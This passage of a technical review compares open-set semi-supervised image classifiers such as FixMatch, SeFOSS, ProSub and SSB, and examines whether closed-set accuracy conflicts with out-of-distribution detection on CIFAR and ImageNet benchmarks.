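Training on unlabelled data made FixMatch more accurate than the labels-only model in all twelve combinations that Wallin and colleagues tested, some of which used house numbers or noise as outliers. However, it lowered AUROC in eight of them. In three of the other four, the labels-only model was already a poor detector because it had only 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels.

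With CIFAR-100 as the known data and 2,500 labels, FixMatch's AUROC was below 0.5, so it usually gave a CIFAR-10 image a higher familiarity score than an image from its own classes. Class sizes may be part of the reason. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so if FixMatch labelled most CIFAR-10 trucks "pickup truck", they would greatly outnumber CIFAR-100's pickup images.

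Wallin and colleagues attribute FixMatch's poor detection to the pseudo-labels it can assign to outliers, which make its predictions on them overconfident. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and CIFAR-100 outliers, they also trained a version of SeFOSS that used the unlabelled data only for self-supervision, with no pseudo-labels. It reached 93.87% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90. This network had learned from the same outliers and could still detect them, which suggests that pseudo-labels cause most of the loss in detection. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* likewise notes that training on unlabelled outliers can improve detection.

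OpenMatch scored higher than both methods on both measures in this test, with 94.82% and 0.96, so good detection doesn't always cost accuracy.

### How many outliers it takes to hurt accuracy

The labels-only model differs from FixMatch in more than its use of outliers, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of outliers. Wallin and colleagues tested that effect more directly by varying the share of CIFAR-100 images in the unlabelled pool, with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels. FixMatch's accuracy held up while these outliers made up less than about 40% of the pool, but its AUROC fell quickly as soon as any were added. UDA, a similar method, behaved the same way. SeFOSS kept an AUROC of around 0.9 until outliers made up about 70% of the pool.

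MixMatch lost accuracy sooner. It trains on blends of two images and their labels, and Wallin and colleagues suspect that this blending works poorly with outliers.

These results contradicted a common belief that outliers mainly harm accuracy. That belief came partly from the 2018 experiment by Oliver and colleagues on the animal classes. Their unlabelled pool always held four classes, so each outlier class they added replaced a known one. In the most extreme setting, the pool contained no images of the known classes. The experiment therefore couldn't separate the harm done by outliers from the loss of useful images.

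He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, object to this kind of design, which they found in several later papers. They kept the known-class images fixed and added outliers in stages. They stress in their abstract that outliers don't necessarily do harm and sometimes help. In their tables, though, as outliers were added, accuracy tended to fall for 13 of the 15 methods tested on CIFAR-10 and 13 of the 14 tested on CIFAR-100. Many of the declines were tiny, but FixMatch's accuracy fell from 61.2% to 36.5% on CIFAR-10 with 100 labels. UDA improved slightly on CIFAR-100, from 38.0% to 39.6%.

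This large drop for FixMatch should be interpreted with some caution. Even with no outliers in the unlabelled pool, FixMatch did no better than the labels-only model, which scored 61.7%. This suggests that the FixMatch baseline was poorly tuned or undertrained.

A 2026 experiment gives a clearer picture of what happens with few labels. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, trained FixMatch with only 40 CIFAR-10 labels and a fixed pool of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, over five seeds. Adding 50,000 outliers had these effects:

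| Outliers added | FixMatch accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 71.34 ± 4.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.53 ± 2.11 |
| House numbers | 70.51 ± 5.60 |
| Random noise | 69.04 ± 3.49 |

The nine-point drop with CIFAR-100 is too large to attribute to chance. Each training step used 448 unlabelled images whatever was in the pool, so adding outliers also halved the number of CIFAR-10 images per step. Adding house numbers or noise halved that number too, with little or no loss of accuracy, so the drop seems to occur mainly because CIFAR-100 images resemble the known classes.

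These experiments suggest that the older belief was partly right. With four labels per class, similar outliers greatly reduce FixMatch's accuracy, but with 400 it can tolerate a pool that is more than a third outliers. This is probably because a classifier trained with many labels calls wolves "dog" fairly consistently, while one trained with few may also call them "cat" or "deer".

One result from Chen, Fu and colleagues doesn't fit the wolf example well. At the end of training, a CIFAR-100 image was only about 2% as likely as a CIFAR-10 image to pass FixMatch's confidence threshold. If so few outliers passed, confident pseudo-labels are unlikely to explain the whole loss of accuracy. More may have passed earlier, when the classifier was less trained, but we can't tell from a figure for the end of training.

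Stable accuracy can also hide changes in the model's predictions. Chen, Fu and colleagues measured how unevenly FixMatch spread its predictions over the classes, using

$$\text{CCI}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log(K\bar p_k)$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over a batch of unlabelled images. The index is zero when the model uses all the classes equally. Adding house numbers raised it from 0.143 to 0.552, although accuracy barely changed. They treat this as hidden damage. But the batch includes the house numbers themselves, so the index would also rise if the model simply put most of them in one or two classes and handled the CIFAR-10 images as well as before.

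### Loosening the threshold

Changing how readily one method assigns pseudo-labels tests the trade-off more directly. SeFOSS pseudo-labels an image if its energy is below a threshold $\tau_{\text{id}}$, which it normally calculates from the energies of the labelled images. In an experiment with 2,500 CIFAR-100 labels and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, Wallin and colleagues set this threshold by hand. They switched off the loss that raises the energy of probable outliers so that it wouldn't affect the comparison.

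| Threshold | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −30 (strictest) | 68.93 | 0.78 |
| −25 | 68.44 | 0.77 |
| −20 | 68.51 | 0.79 |
| −15 | 68.35 | 0.78 |
| −10 | 70.21 | 0.68 |
| −5 (loosest) | 69.25 | 0.57 |

Wallin and colleagues describe the looser settings as a "lower" threshold, but under their formula a higher value accepts more images.

Moving from −30 to −15 changes almost nothing, perhaps because few images have energies that low and nearly all the effect comes from self-supervision. Moving from −15 to −10 raises accuracy by 1.86 points and lowers AUROC by 0.10. They explain that more images get pseudo-labels, which helps classification, but many of those images are outliers.

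The loss in detection is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. At −5, accuracy is only 0.32 points higher than at −30 and lower than at −10, so accepting even more images doesn't raise accuracy further. The sweep results don't include spreads, but the full method's accuracy in the same setting varied by 0.26 points over five runs, so the gain at −10 is probably real, but the gain at −5 could be chance.

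### What strict filtering throws away

A strict threshold can instead remove useful images of known classes. A dog photographed from behind may look unfamiliar to a classifier that has seen few labelled dogs and so get a high OOD score, just as a wolf might. A filter strict enough to remove the wolf is likely to remove this dog too. Yet, given the right label, the classifier could learn more from this dog than from one it already recognises with 99% confidence.

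Fan and colleagues found that filtering unlabelled data with a detector often removes many inliers along with the outliers, leaving much of the data unused. Kong and colleagues call this over-rejection and consider it worst when labels are scarce, as in the tests where OpenMatch rejected nearly everything.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Semi-supervised Learning by Wisely Leveraging Open-set Data*, choose images by how they affect training, whichever class they belong to. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient on the labelled images and $g_x$ the gradient from an unlabelled image $x$. Their method, WiseOpen, keeps the image only if

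$$\lVert g_x-\bar g\rVert<\sqrt{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is a threshold. An outlier can pass this test and an inlier can fail it. Calculating a gradient for every image is slow, so a cheaper version drops the images with the highest loss instead.

Yang and colleagues tested their selection method on Tiny ImageNet with 120 known classes and 50 labels per class. A model trained on the labelled images alone reached 42.31% accuracy, and OpenMatch reached 47.33%. OpenMatch keeps suspected outliers out of its pseudo-labelling step, but its other unlabelled losses use all the unlabelled images. When they applied their selection to all of OpenMatch's unlabelled losses, accuracy rose to 49.75%.

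The filter behind that result dropped only about 5% of the pool, or 4,400 of 88,000 images. About 40,000 images in the pool were outliers, so at least 89% of them stayed in. Evidently, the best results didn't require removing most of the outliers.

The 49.75% comes from the best of four versions of WiseOpen, which together averaged a gain of 1.94 points over OpenMatch. With FixMatch as the base method, the two versions tested made no real difference, scoring 44.90% and 44.98% compared with 45.11% for FixMatch alone. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what the base method does with the images it keeps.

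### Which images pull against the labels

Chen and colleagues, who proposed the GGR correction, offer an explanation for why filtering the unlabelled pool and using all of it can both lower accuracy. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the loss on labelled images and $g_u$ the gradient of the loss on unlabelled ones. A small step to reduce the unlabelled loss also reduces the labelled loss if the inner product $\langle g_s,g_u\rangle$ is positive, but increases it if the inner product is negative. If the gradients are orthogonal, the inner product is zero and the step has almost no immediate effect on the labelled loss.

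The study compared the gradients from different kinds of unlabelled image with an ideal supervised direction. Outlier gradients were mostly close to orthogonal to it, so they acted like random noise, which can still weaken learning when there is a lot of it. Gradients from difficult inliers with the wrong pseudo-label often pointed in the opposite direction to the supervised one.

The logits show why a mislabelled inlier is so harmful. Suppose a dog gets probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", with the rest spread evenly over the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. The correct label and the pseudo-label "cat" give gradients whose inner product is

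$$\sum_k p_k^2-p_{\text{dog}}-p_{\text{cat}}\approx0.45-0.90=-0.45$$

Their cosine similarity is −0.97, so the pseudo-label pushes the logits in almost exactly the wrong direction. None of the ten classes is correct for a wolf, so a wolf's pseudo-label can't conflict with a correct class.

This account may also explain the SeFOSS results. If an outlier's gradient is orthogonal to the supervised gradient, training on that outlier barely affects the labelled loss, so accuracy can stay high. The training step still lowers the outlier's OOD score, so AUROC falls.

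Near-orthogonality between the labelled and unlabelled gradients is weak evidence on its own. Two random directions in a space with $D$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt D$, which is 0.0008 for a network with 1.5 million parameters. Chen, Fu and colleagues compared the two gradients in FixMatch's final layer and found an average cosine of about zero, both with a clean unlabelled pool and with one in which half the images came from CIFAR-100. A value near zero therefore doesn't show that a pool contains outliers. Their measure combines all the images in a batch, so it could also miss a few mislabelled inliers whose gradients oppose the labelled gradient.

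GGR changes only the unlabelled gradient, using this formula:

$$\tilde g_u=\begin{cases}g_u-\dfrac{\langle g_u,g_s\rangle}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s & \text{if }\langle g_u,g_s\rangle<0\\[2ex] g_u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $g_s=(2,0)$ and $g_u=(-1,3)$, the inner product is −2 and the corrected gradient is $(0,3)$. The correction removes only the component of $g_u$ that points against $g_s$, which is the smallest change to $g_u$ that removes the conflict.

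Chen and colleagues use a simple mixture model to compare this correction with the alternatives. They write the unlabelled gradient as

$$g_u=\beta g_s^{*}+\epsilon$$

where $g_s^{*}$ is the true supervised gradient, $\beta$ measures how far the unlabelled data helps or opposes it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The noise averages zero and is always exactly orthogonal to $g_s^{*}$. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the unlabelled loss, the expected progress along the supervised direction, in units of $\lVert g_s^{*}\rVert$, is

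| Strategy | Expected progress |
|---|---|
| Reject the unlabelled gradient | $1$ |
| Use it unchanged | $1+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\beta]$ |
| Correct it with GGR | $1+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\beta)]$ |

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and $\beta$ is 0.5 in 70% of steps and −1.5 in the other 30%. Rejecting the unlabelled gradient gives progress of 1, using it unchanged gives 0.9, and GGR gives 1.35.

In this model GGR can never do worse than filtering, but the comparison favours GGR because "filtering" here means discarding the whole unlabelled gradient, while a real filter keeps the images it accepts. The model also assumes that GGR uses the true supervised gradient. In practice GGR estimates it from a small batch of labelled images, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy estimate can make the correction unstable. Their guarantee covers only the labelled loss over one sufficiently small step,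 in the part of the network that GGR corrects, so the total loss might not fall and the final model might not be better.

GGR also works on the combined gradient of a batch. If nine helpful images outweigh one mislabelled image of a dog, the inner product stays positive and GGR leaves the dog image's harmful contribution unchanged.

One of the paper's control experiments supports keeping the orthogonal part. Discarding the entire unlabelled gradient whenever it conflicted with the labelled one gave lower closed-set accuracy than GGR in all eight comparisons, and lower accuracy than no correction at all in five. On CIFAR-10 with five labels per class, for example, it cut IOMatch's accuracy by about four points, to 85.63%. These results have no spreads and come from the same table that shows unusually large gains for GGR.

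GGR offers little direct protection for outlier detection. If outlier gradients are mostly orthogonal to the supervised gradient, GGR leaves most of them in place, including the part that pulls a wolf image towards the dog class. Chen and colleagues report that GGR raised open-set balanced accuracy in 16 of 18 CIFAR comparisons. Better classification of the known classes could account for much of that gain, because balanced accuracy gives outliers so little weight. AUROC would measure more directly whether the model got better at ranking outliers above inliers.

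## Whether accuracy and detection have to conflict

FixMatch's results suggest that a classifier has to get somewhat worse at detecting outliers to gain accuracy from a mixed pool. Research on ordinary supervised classifiers, which are trained without outliers, started from nearly the opposite view.

### Do better classifiers detect outliers better?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, argued that outlier detection may need little more than a good closed-set classifier. They trained a plain classifier with the softmax score and two versions of ARPL, which learns a point for each class that represents everything outside it and scores images by their distance from those points. The tests used the standard benchmarks of the time, which ranged from handwritten digits with six known and four unknown classes to TinyImageNet with 20 known and 180 unknown. Across the results,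 closed-set accuracy and AUROC had a Pearson correlation of 0.95.

Some of the agreement between accuracy and AUROC probably comes from pooling easy and hard datasets. Most methods do well on both measures with digits and worse on both with TinyImageNet, so the two could be correlated in the pooled results even if they were unrelated within each dataset.

A second test avoids this problem. Vaze and colleagues tested networks of several designs, all trained to recognise the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, on two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. The "hard" set resembled the known classes and the "easy" set did not. The correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one. Among the ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00, but these networks differ mainly in depth, so this mostly shows that deeper ResNets are better at both tasks. A vision transformer departed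 from the trend, but its pretraining had included some of the supposedly unknown classes.

Vaze and colleagues also deliberately raised accuracy to see whether detection would improve. They trained the plain classifier for longer, with stronger augmentation and label smoothing, and used the largest logit as the detection score. This improved baseline beat the best published AUROC on four of the six standard benchmarks.

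Their explanation relies on calibration. A classifier that minimises cross-entropy on unlimited data is perfectly calibrated, so they expect a classifier with lower test error to be closer to that ideal and to have low confidence when its prediction is likely to be wrong. But calibration only constrains confidence on inputs from the known classes, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on animals and still label a truck as a horse with 99% confidence.

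### Fifty-six versions of one network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, removed network design from the comparison. All 56 of their models are ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, and only the training recipe differs. They applied 21 detectors to every model, none of which requires retraining it, and tested them on eight outlier datasets in four categories:

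- near outliers, from classes similar to ImageNet's
- far outliers, such as textures and the plants and animals of iNaturalist
- extreme outliers, meaning handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing
- synthetic images that imitate problems such as a failed sensor

AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined. The rank correlation between the two was 0.38 below that level, −0.082 above it, and 0.04 over all the models.

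These correlations appear to pool every combination of model, detector and dataset, which makes the pattern look weaker than it is. Averaging each model's AUROC first gives a rank correlation of about −0.5 among the 26 models that are more accurate than the original. Here are some of those averages:

| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, strong | 62.86 | 79.85 |
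| Adversarial training, zero strength | 75.90 | 88.90 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 84.13 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 89.72 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 79.65 |
| timm A1 | 80.14 | 84.65 |
| timm A1h | 80.15 | 75.69 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 74.33 |

Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network, so when the alteration has zero strength, it is ordinary training. AugMix combines several distorted versions of one image. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. The last three recipes come from software libraries and combine many such techniques.

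The two timm models have the same accuracy to within 0.01 points, but their AUROCs differ by nearly nine points. AugMix and MixUp differ by 0.08 points in accuracy and more than five in AUROC. Accuracy therefore predicts detection poorly among well-trained models. However, the study has only one network per recipe, so it can't show how much a new seed would change these averages.

Calibration error was hardly a better guide, with an overall rank correlation of −0.17. Most of that correlation came from adversarially trained models, and there was little or no relationship within the other groups. This is evidence against the calibration argument, at least for models trained with modern recipes.

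The results do suggest a simpler reason why accuracy and AUROC often rise together. Krumpl and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified inliers. If $a$ is closed-set accuracy, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{AUROC}=a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}+(1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

With the softmax score, the average AUROC was 90.72% for correctly classified inliers and 67.70% for misclassified ones, because a classifier tends to be unsure about images it gets wrong and so scores them like outliers. If accuracy rose by ten points and nothing else changed, AUROC would rise by 2.3 points. With GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of the features in several layers, the averages were 89.67% and 89.66%, so a gain in accuracy would not raise AUROC in this way.

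The decline at high accuracy also depends on the detector. MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 compress the network's features and narrow the range of its largest logits, so inliers and outliers overlap more. With iNaturalist images as outliers, the largest-logit detector had an FPR95 of 30.62% on the original network and 77.52% with TorchVision 2. For ReAct, a detector that clips unusually high activations, FPR95 rose from 16.75% to 88.55%. Krumpl and colleagues re-tuned the detectors for each model, using validation data that included outliers, so outdated settings don't explain the worse results. GRAM's AUROC was on average only 1.74 points lower than on the original network.

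An analysis of variance supports this. The outlier category accounts for 34% of the variation in AUROC and the pairing of model and detector for 21%, compared with 10% for the model alone and 7% for the detector alone.

Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. Vaze and colleagues compared networks of different designs and sizes, or improved a small network from a low starting accuracy. Under those conditions, accuracy and detection performance tend to rise together. Krumpl and colleagues kept the design fixed and raised accuracy further with heavier regularisation. They also tested four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection.

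### Separate heads for the two tasks

Neither study trained on unlabelled outliers. In OSSL, the classifier and the detector usually share a feature extractor, and their losses can conflict when pseudo-labels pull some trucks towards the horses while the detector's loss pushes the two classes apart. In SSB (Simple but Strong Baseline), Fan and colleagues gave each task its own projection head, a two-layer network between the shared features and the task's final layer.

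Suppose one shared feature measures how horse-like an image is and another measures whether it has wheels. With separate heads, the classifier's head can ignore the wheel feature and put a truck labelled "horse" next to the real horses, while the detector's head can still use that feature. If both tasks use the same head, removing the wheel feature for the classifier removes it for the detector too.

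The classifier in SSB trains on every image that passes FixMatch's confidence threshold, without filtering out outliers. The detector is a set of one-vs-all classifiers like OpenMatch's, trained with an extra step called pseudo-negative mining. If the cat classifier gives an unlabelled image less than a 1% chance of being a cat, the image becomes a negative example for that classifier. Deciding that a truck is not a cat is much easier than deciding what it is, so these negative labels are rarely wrong.

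Fan and colleagues tested the design on the animals-and-vehicles split of CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class. AUROC here is for seen outliers.

| Projection heads | Confident pseudo-labels | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 78.05 | 89.67 |
| One shared | No | 76.75 | 91.92 |
| Two separate | No | 78.47 | 90.92 |
| None | Yes | 90.28 | 63.46 |
| One shared | Yes | 90.93 | 63.87 |
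| Two separate | Yes | 91.65 | 94.76 |

Without projection heads, confident pseudo-labels raise accuracy by 12 points and lower AUROC by 26 points. Adding a shared head barely changes either effect, so the extra layers alone don't resolve the conflict. With separate heads, accuracy stays above 91% and AUROC is higher than in any other version.

All six results come from a single data split, so small differences, such as 78.05% against 78.47%, mean very little. The 31-point gap in AUROC between shared and separate heads is too large to dismiss for that reason, but testing on more splits would show how reliably separate heads restore detection.

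Another test suggests that the heads do learn different things. When Fan and colleagues trained a new one-layer detector on the output of the classifier's head, AUROC on seen outliers fell from 89.18% to 53.99%. That output contained almost no information that this simple detector could use to identify outliers.

In this experiment, the outliers also helped classification without spoiling detection. They made up about 42% of the pseudo-labelled images, and removing them using the true labels lowered accuracy from 91.65% to 88.28%.

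Pseudo-negative mining contributed less than the heads. Without it, the full model still had an AUROC of 90.03%.

Fan and colleagues also added the separate heads and their detector losses to three earlier methods, OpenMatch, MTCF and T2T, and removed the outlier filters. On CIFAR-100 with 55 known classes and 25 labels per class, all three methods improved in both accuracy and AUROC. OpenMatch improved from 68.53% to 71.00% in accuracy and from 80.00% to 82.62% in AUROC, while MTCF gained only 0.18 points of accuracy.

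### ProSub and the choice of score

ProSub, the successor to SeFOSS, changes the OOD score. Wallin and colleagues start from the observation that a classifier's features for labelled images gather around one average point per class. These class means span a subspace of the feature space, and the score measures how far an image's features point away from it. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and $f$ is the image's feature vector, then

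$$c(x)=\frac{\lVert QQ^{\top}f\rVert}{\lVert f\rVert},\qquad s_{\text{sub}}(x)=-c(x)$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the features and the subspace.

For example, suppose that features have three dimensions and the means for "cat" and "dog" lie along the first two axes. An image with features (1, 1, 3) points mostly along the third axis. Its cosine with the plane spanned by the two means is 0.43, so it is probably an outlier. An animal halfway between cat and dog, with features (2, 2, 0.3), has a cosine of 0.99 with the plane but only 0.70 with either class mean. Unlike the subspace score, a score based on the nearest class would penalise this image for being hard to classify.

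Training begins with a warm-up that uses only the labelled images and the self-supervision from SeFOSS. ProSub then adds pseudo-labels for probable inliers and a loss that pushes $c$ up for probable inliers and down for probable outliers. To decide which are which, it fits one Beta distribution to the cosines of inliers and another to those of outliers, and applies Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{inlier}\mid c)=\frac{\rho\,p_{\text{in}}(c)}{\rho\,p_{\text{in}}(c)+(1-\rho)\,p_{\text{out}}(c)}$$

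Here $\rho$ is the share of inliers in the pool. An image with a 70% probability of being an inlier counts as one in about 70% of the steps that use it. Wallin and colleagues set $\rho$ to its true value in their experiments, which a user wouldn't normally know, but they report that the choice of $\rho$ isn't critical.

The comparison covers four scores on two networks. One is a ProSub model at the end of its warm-up, before any loss had acted directly on the score. The other was trained with labels for all the known-class images but no outliers. The first test uses CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, and the second uses 50 known and 50 outlier classes from ImageNet. The percentages are closed-set accuracies, and the other figures are AUROCs.

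| Test and model | Softmax | Energy | Largest logit | Subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ProSub (62%) | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100, supervised (79%) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet, ProSub (64%) | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet, supervised (72%) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-100, the more accurate model is the better detector when energy is the score, as Vaze and colleagues would predict. With the subspace score, the less accurate model is better, reaching 0.92 compared with the supervised model's best result of 0.81. This fits the finding of Krumpl and colleagues that a score has to suit the way the model was trained.

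The two models differ in more than accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the training matters. Only ProSub was trained on unlabelled images from the outlier classes. Wallin and colleagues credit self-supervision on the whole pool, but separating its effect from that of exposure to outliers would require a model trained with self-supervision on the known classes alone.

In ProSub, accuracy and AUROC rose together as components were added. With 10,000 CIFAR-100 labels, a version without self-supervision or the subspace loss had 70.24% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.63. Adding self-supervision raised these to 78.26% and 0.96, and adding the subspace loss as well raised them to 79.46% and 0.98.

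### Comparing methods on both numbers

A simple way to compare methods is to plot their accuracy against their AUROC. Method A beats method B if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The choice among methods that no other method beats depends on how much a user values each measure.

The table applies this rule to results that Wallin and colleagues compiled. Each entry gives accuracy in percent, then AUROC. Bold marks the methods that no other method in the column beats.

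| Method | CIFAR-10, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 2,500 labels | ImageNet-30, 2,600 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 54.51 / 0.62 | 34.62 / 0.61 | 63.15 / 0.71 |
| FixMatch | 92.70 / 0.66 | 71.95 / 0.46 | **94.11 / 0.52** |
| MTCF | 82.96 / 0.81 | 40.46 / 0.82 | 86.40 / 0.94 |
| T2T | 86.99 / 0.57 | 38.30 / 0.63 | 89.81 / 0.80 |
| OpenMatch | **92.20 / 0.93** | 63.33 / 0.86 | 89.6 / 0.96 |
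| IOMatch | 91.77 / 0.69 | 68.89 / 0.56 | 87.52 / 0.80 |
| SeFOSS | 91.49 / 0.90 | 68.48 / 0.79 | 92.53 / 0.97 |
| ProSub | **92.81 / 0.92** | **74.16 / 0.97** | **93.37 / 0.98** |

On CIFAR-100, ProSub beats all the other methods. On CIFAR-10, five methods have accuracies within 1.4 points of one another, but their AUROCs range from 0.66 to 0.93, so comparing accuracy alone would miss most of the difference between them.

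The plot also needs error bars. On CIFAR-10, ProSub scores higher than FixMatch on both accuracy and AUROC, but its lead in accuracy is 0.11 points and its own accuracy has a spread of 0.60 over three runs. It is fairer to describe ProSub as equally accurate and much better at detection. On ImageNet-30, FixMatch is more accurate by 0.74 points, or about 15 of the 2,000 test images, so ProSub does not beat it on both measures. But FixMatch's AUROC there is 0.52, which few users would accept for such a small gain in accuracy.

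Multiplying accuracy by AUROC gives a single ranking but hides the trade-off between them. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) ranks detectors of new cyberattacks by this product, which it calls OpenAUC. Its own model has the highest product, with a higher AUROC than its rivals but a lower accuracy than some of them. A plot of accuracy against AUROC would show that it doesn't beat those more accurate rivals on both measures. Wang and colleagues defined OpenAUC differently, as accuracy times the AUROC for correctly classified inliers only.

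OSSL papers from 2026 often lack the results needed for such a plot. Chen and colleagues report balanced accuracy for GGR instead of AUROC. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, from October 2026, compares its method with 13 earlier ones on five datasets, but its main results give only accuracy, even though part of the new method is meant to separate outliers from known classes. FixMatch was the most accurate of the earlier methods on CIFAR-100 with ten labels per class, but Wallin and colleagues' results show that such a ranking reveals little about how well a method detects outliers.

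The January 2026 paper *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* does report both sides, in a different form. For its model, SemiHOC, the measure is the average number of steps between the predicted and the correct place in the tree of classes, so lower is better. These are results on iNaturalist19, a collection of plant and animal photographs, with 50 labels per class:

| Training | Known classes | Unknown classes |
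|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FixMatch-style pseudo-labels | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| SemiHOC | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Correct pseudo-labels for the whole pool | 0.58 | 0.37 |

FixMatch-style training shows the familiar trade-off, improving results on known classes but worsening them on unknown classes. SemiHOC improves on the labels-only model in both columns. It can assign a pseudo-label for a broad branch of the tree instead of a single species, and it blocks labels that first appear unusually late in training, because those are often too specific. The method in the last row uses information that no real user has, but its results show that both numbers could still improve a good deal.

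### A trade-off, a correlation or a limit?

The claim that accuracy and detection conflict can mean that changing a setting within one method improves one and worsens the other, and there is good evidence for this. Loosening SeFOSS's energy threshold had this effect up to a point. Raising SemiHOC's learning rate or dropout also has it, because the model becomes less confident, which helps with unknown classes and hurts with known ones. But some changes worsen both. Replacing ProSub's probabilities with an automatic Otsu threshold lowered accuracy from 74.11% to 70.75% and AUROC from 0.97 to 0.67.

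The claim can also mean that more accurate models tend to be worse detectors. Whether that holds depends on the models and the detection score. Accuracy and detection performance are positively correlated among ResNets of different sizes but negatively correlated among ResNet-50s with heavy regularisation, so neither result is enough to predict what a new OSSL method will do.

A system can be excellent at both accuracy and detection, at least by these two measures, if it combines two separately trained networks. On ImageNet-30, taking the class from FixMatch and the OOD score from ProSub would give 94.11% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.98. That pair would beat every method in the ImageNet-30 column, and any two methods can be combined in the same way. Training and running both networks takes roughly twice the compute, so it remains an open question how well one network of a given size can do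 both jobs. SSB's separate heads are a step in this direction that adds little compute, and none of these papers proves a limit for a single network.

By the limits given earlier, such a pair would have an OpenAUC between 92.1% and 94.1%, and ProSub alone has one between 91.4% and 93.4%. These ranges overlap, so ProSub alone could still score higher on this joint measure if most of the images it mistakenly ranks as outliers are ones it also misclassifies.

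## Why a result on one split may not carry over to other outliers

An OOD score can rank one set of outliers perfectly and another exactly backwards, even when the classifier makes no mistakes on the known classes. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) shows how with two toy datasets of points in the plane, with two known classes. The two scores are the softmax score of a linear classifier and the distance from a test point to the nearest training point.

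| Toy dataset | AUROC, softmax score (%) | AUROC, distance score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 100 |
| Second | 100 | 32.5 |

In the first dataset, the known classes form tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the outliers cluster around (6.5, 6.5). A linear classifier puts its boundary about halfway between the two known clusters. Its top probability depends only on the distance $d(x)$ from that boundary:

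$$\max_k p_k(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,d(x)}}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The outliers lie about three times as far from the boundary as the known clusters do, so the classifier is more confident about every outlier than about any known point. The distance score gets the order right, because the outliers are roughly ten units or more from any training point.

In the second dataset, most known points lie on two wide rings centred on (−5, −5) and (8, 8). The first class also has six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8), and the outliers cluster nearby, around the origin. Softmax ranks the outliers perfectly because they are closer to the boundary than the known points are. But the outliers are only about one unit from the stray points, while neighbouring points on the rings are 1.0 or 1.7 units apart. These gaps are often wider in practice because half the known points are in the test set. The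 distance score therefore ranks many known points as more unusual than the outliers.

A different distance score solves the second problem. AUROC rises from 32.5% to 100% if the score averages the distances to all the training points in each class and then takes the smaller average. If it takes the mean of the two class averages instead, AUROC is 0%.

### Sixteen pairs of real datasets

The toy datasets prove only that such reversals are possible. To see whether they happen with photographs, Tajwar and colleagues trained ordinary supervised classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN, and tested them on 16 pairs of known and outlier datasets. One of the scores was the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features $f$ to the nearest class mean $\mu_k$:

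$$s_{\text{Mah}}(x)=\min_k\,(f-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_k)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within a class, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where known images vary a lot. The table gives some of the AUROCs with all the training images and with only 10% of them. LSUN is a collection of scenes such as bedrooms.

| Known data | Outliers | Softmax, all data (%) | Mahalanobis, all data (%) | Softmax, 10% of data (%) | Mahalanobis, 10% of data (%) |
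|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7 | 89.7 | 77.8 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.0 | 95.1 | 60.5 | 89.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 80.7 | 88.1 | 55.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 82.7 | 86.9 | 66.1 | 50.9 |

With all the data, the Mahalanobis score beat softmax on 14 of the 16 pairs. In both exceptions, the known data was CIFAR-100 and the outliers were near outliers, meaning they resembled the known classes. One outlier set was CIFAR-10 and the other was STL-10, which has almost the same classes as CIFAR-10. House numbers are far outliers because they have little in common with animals or vehicles.

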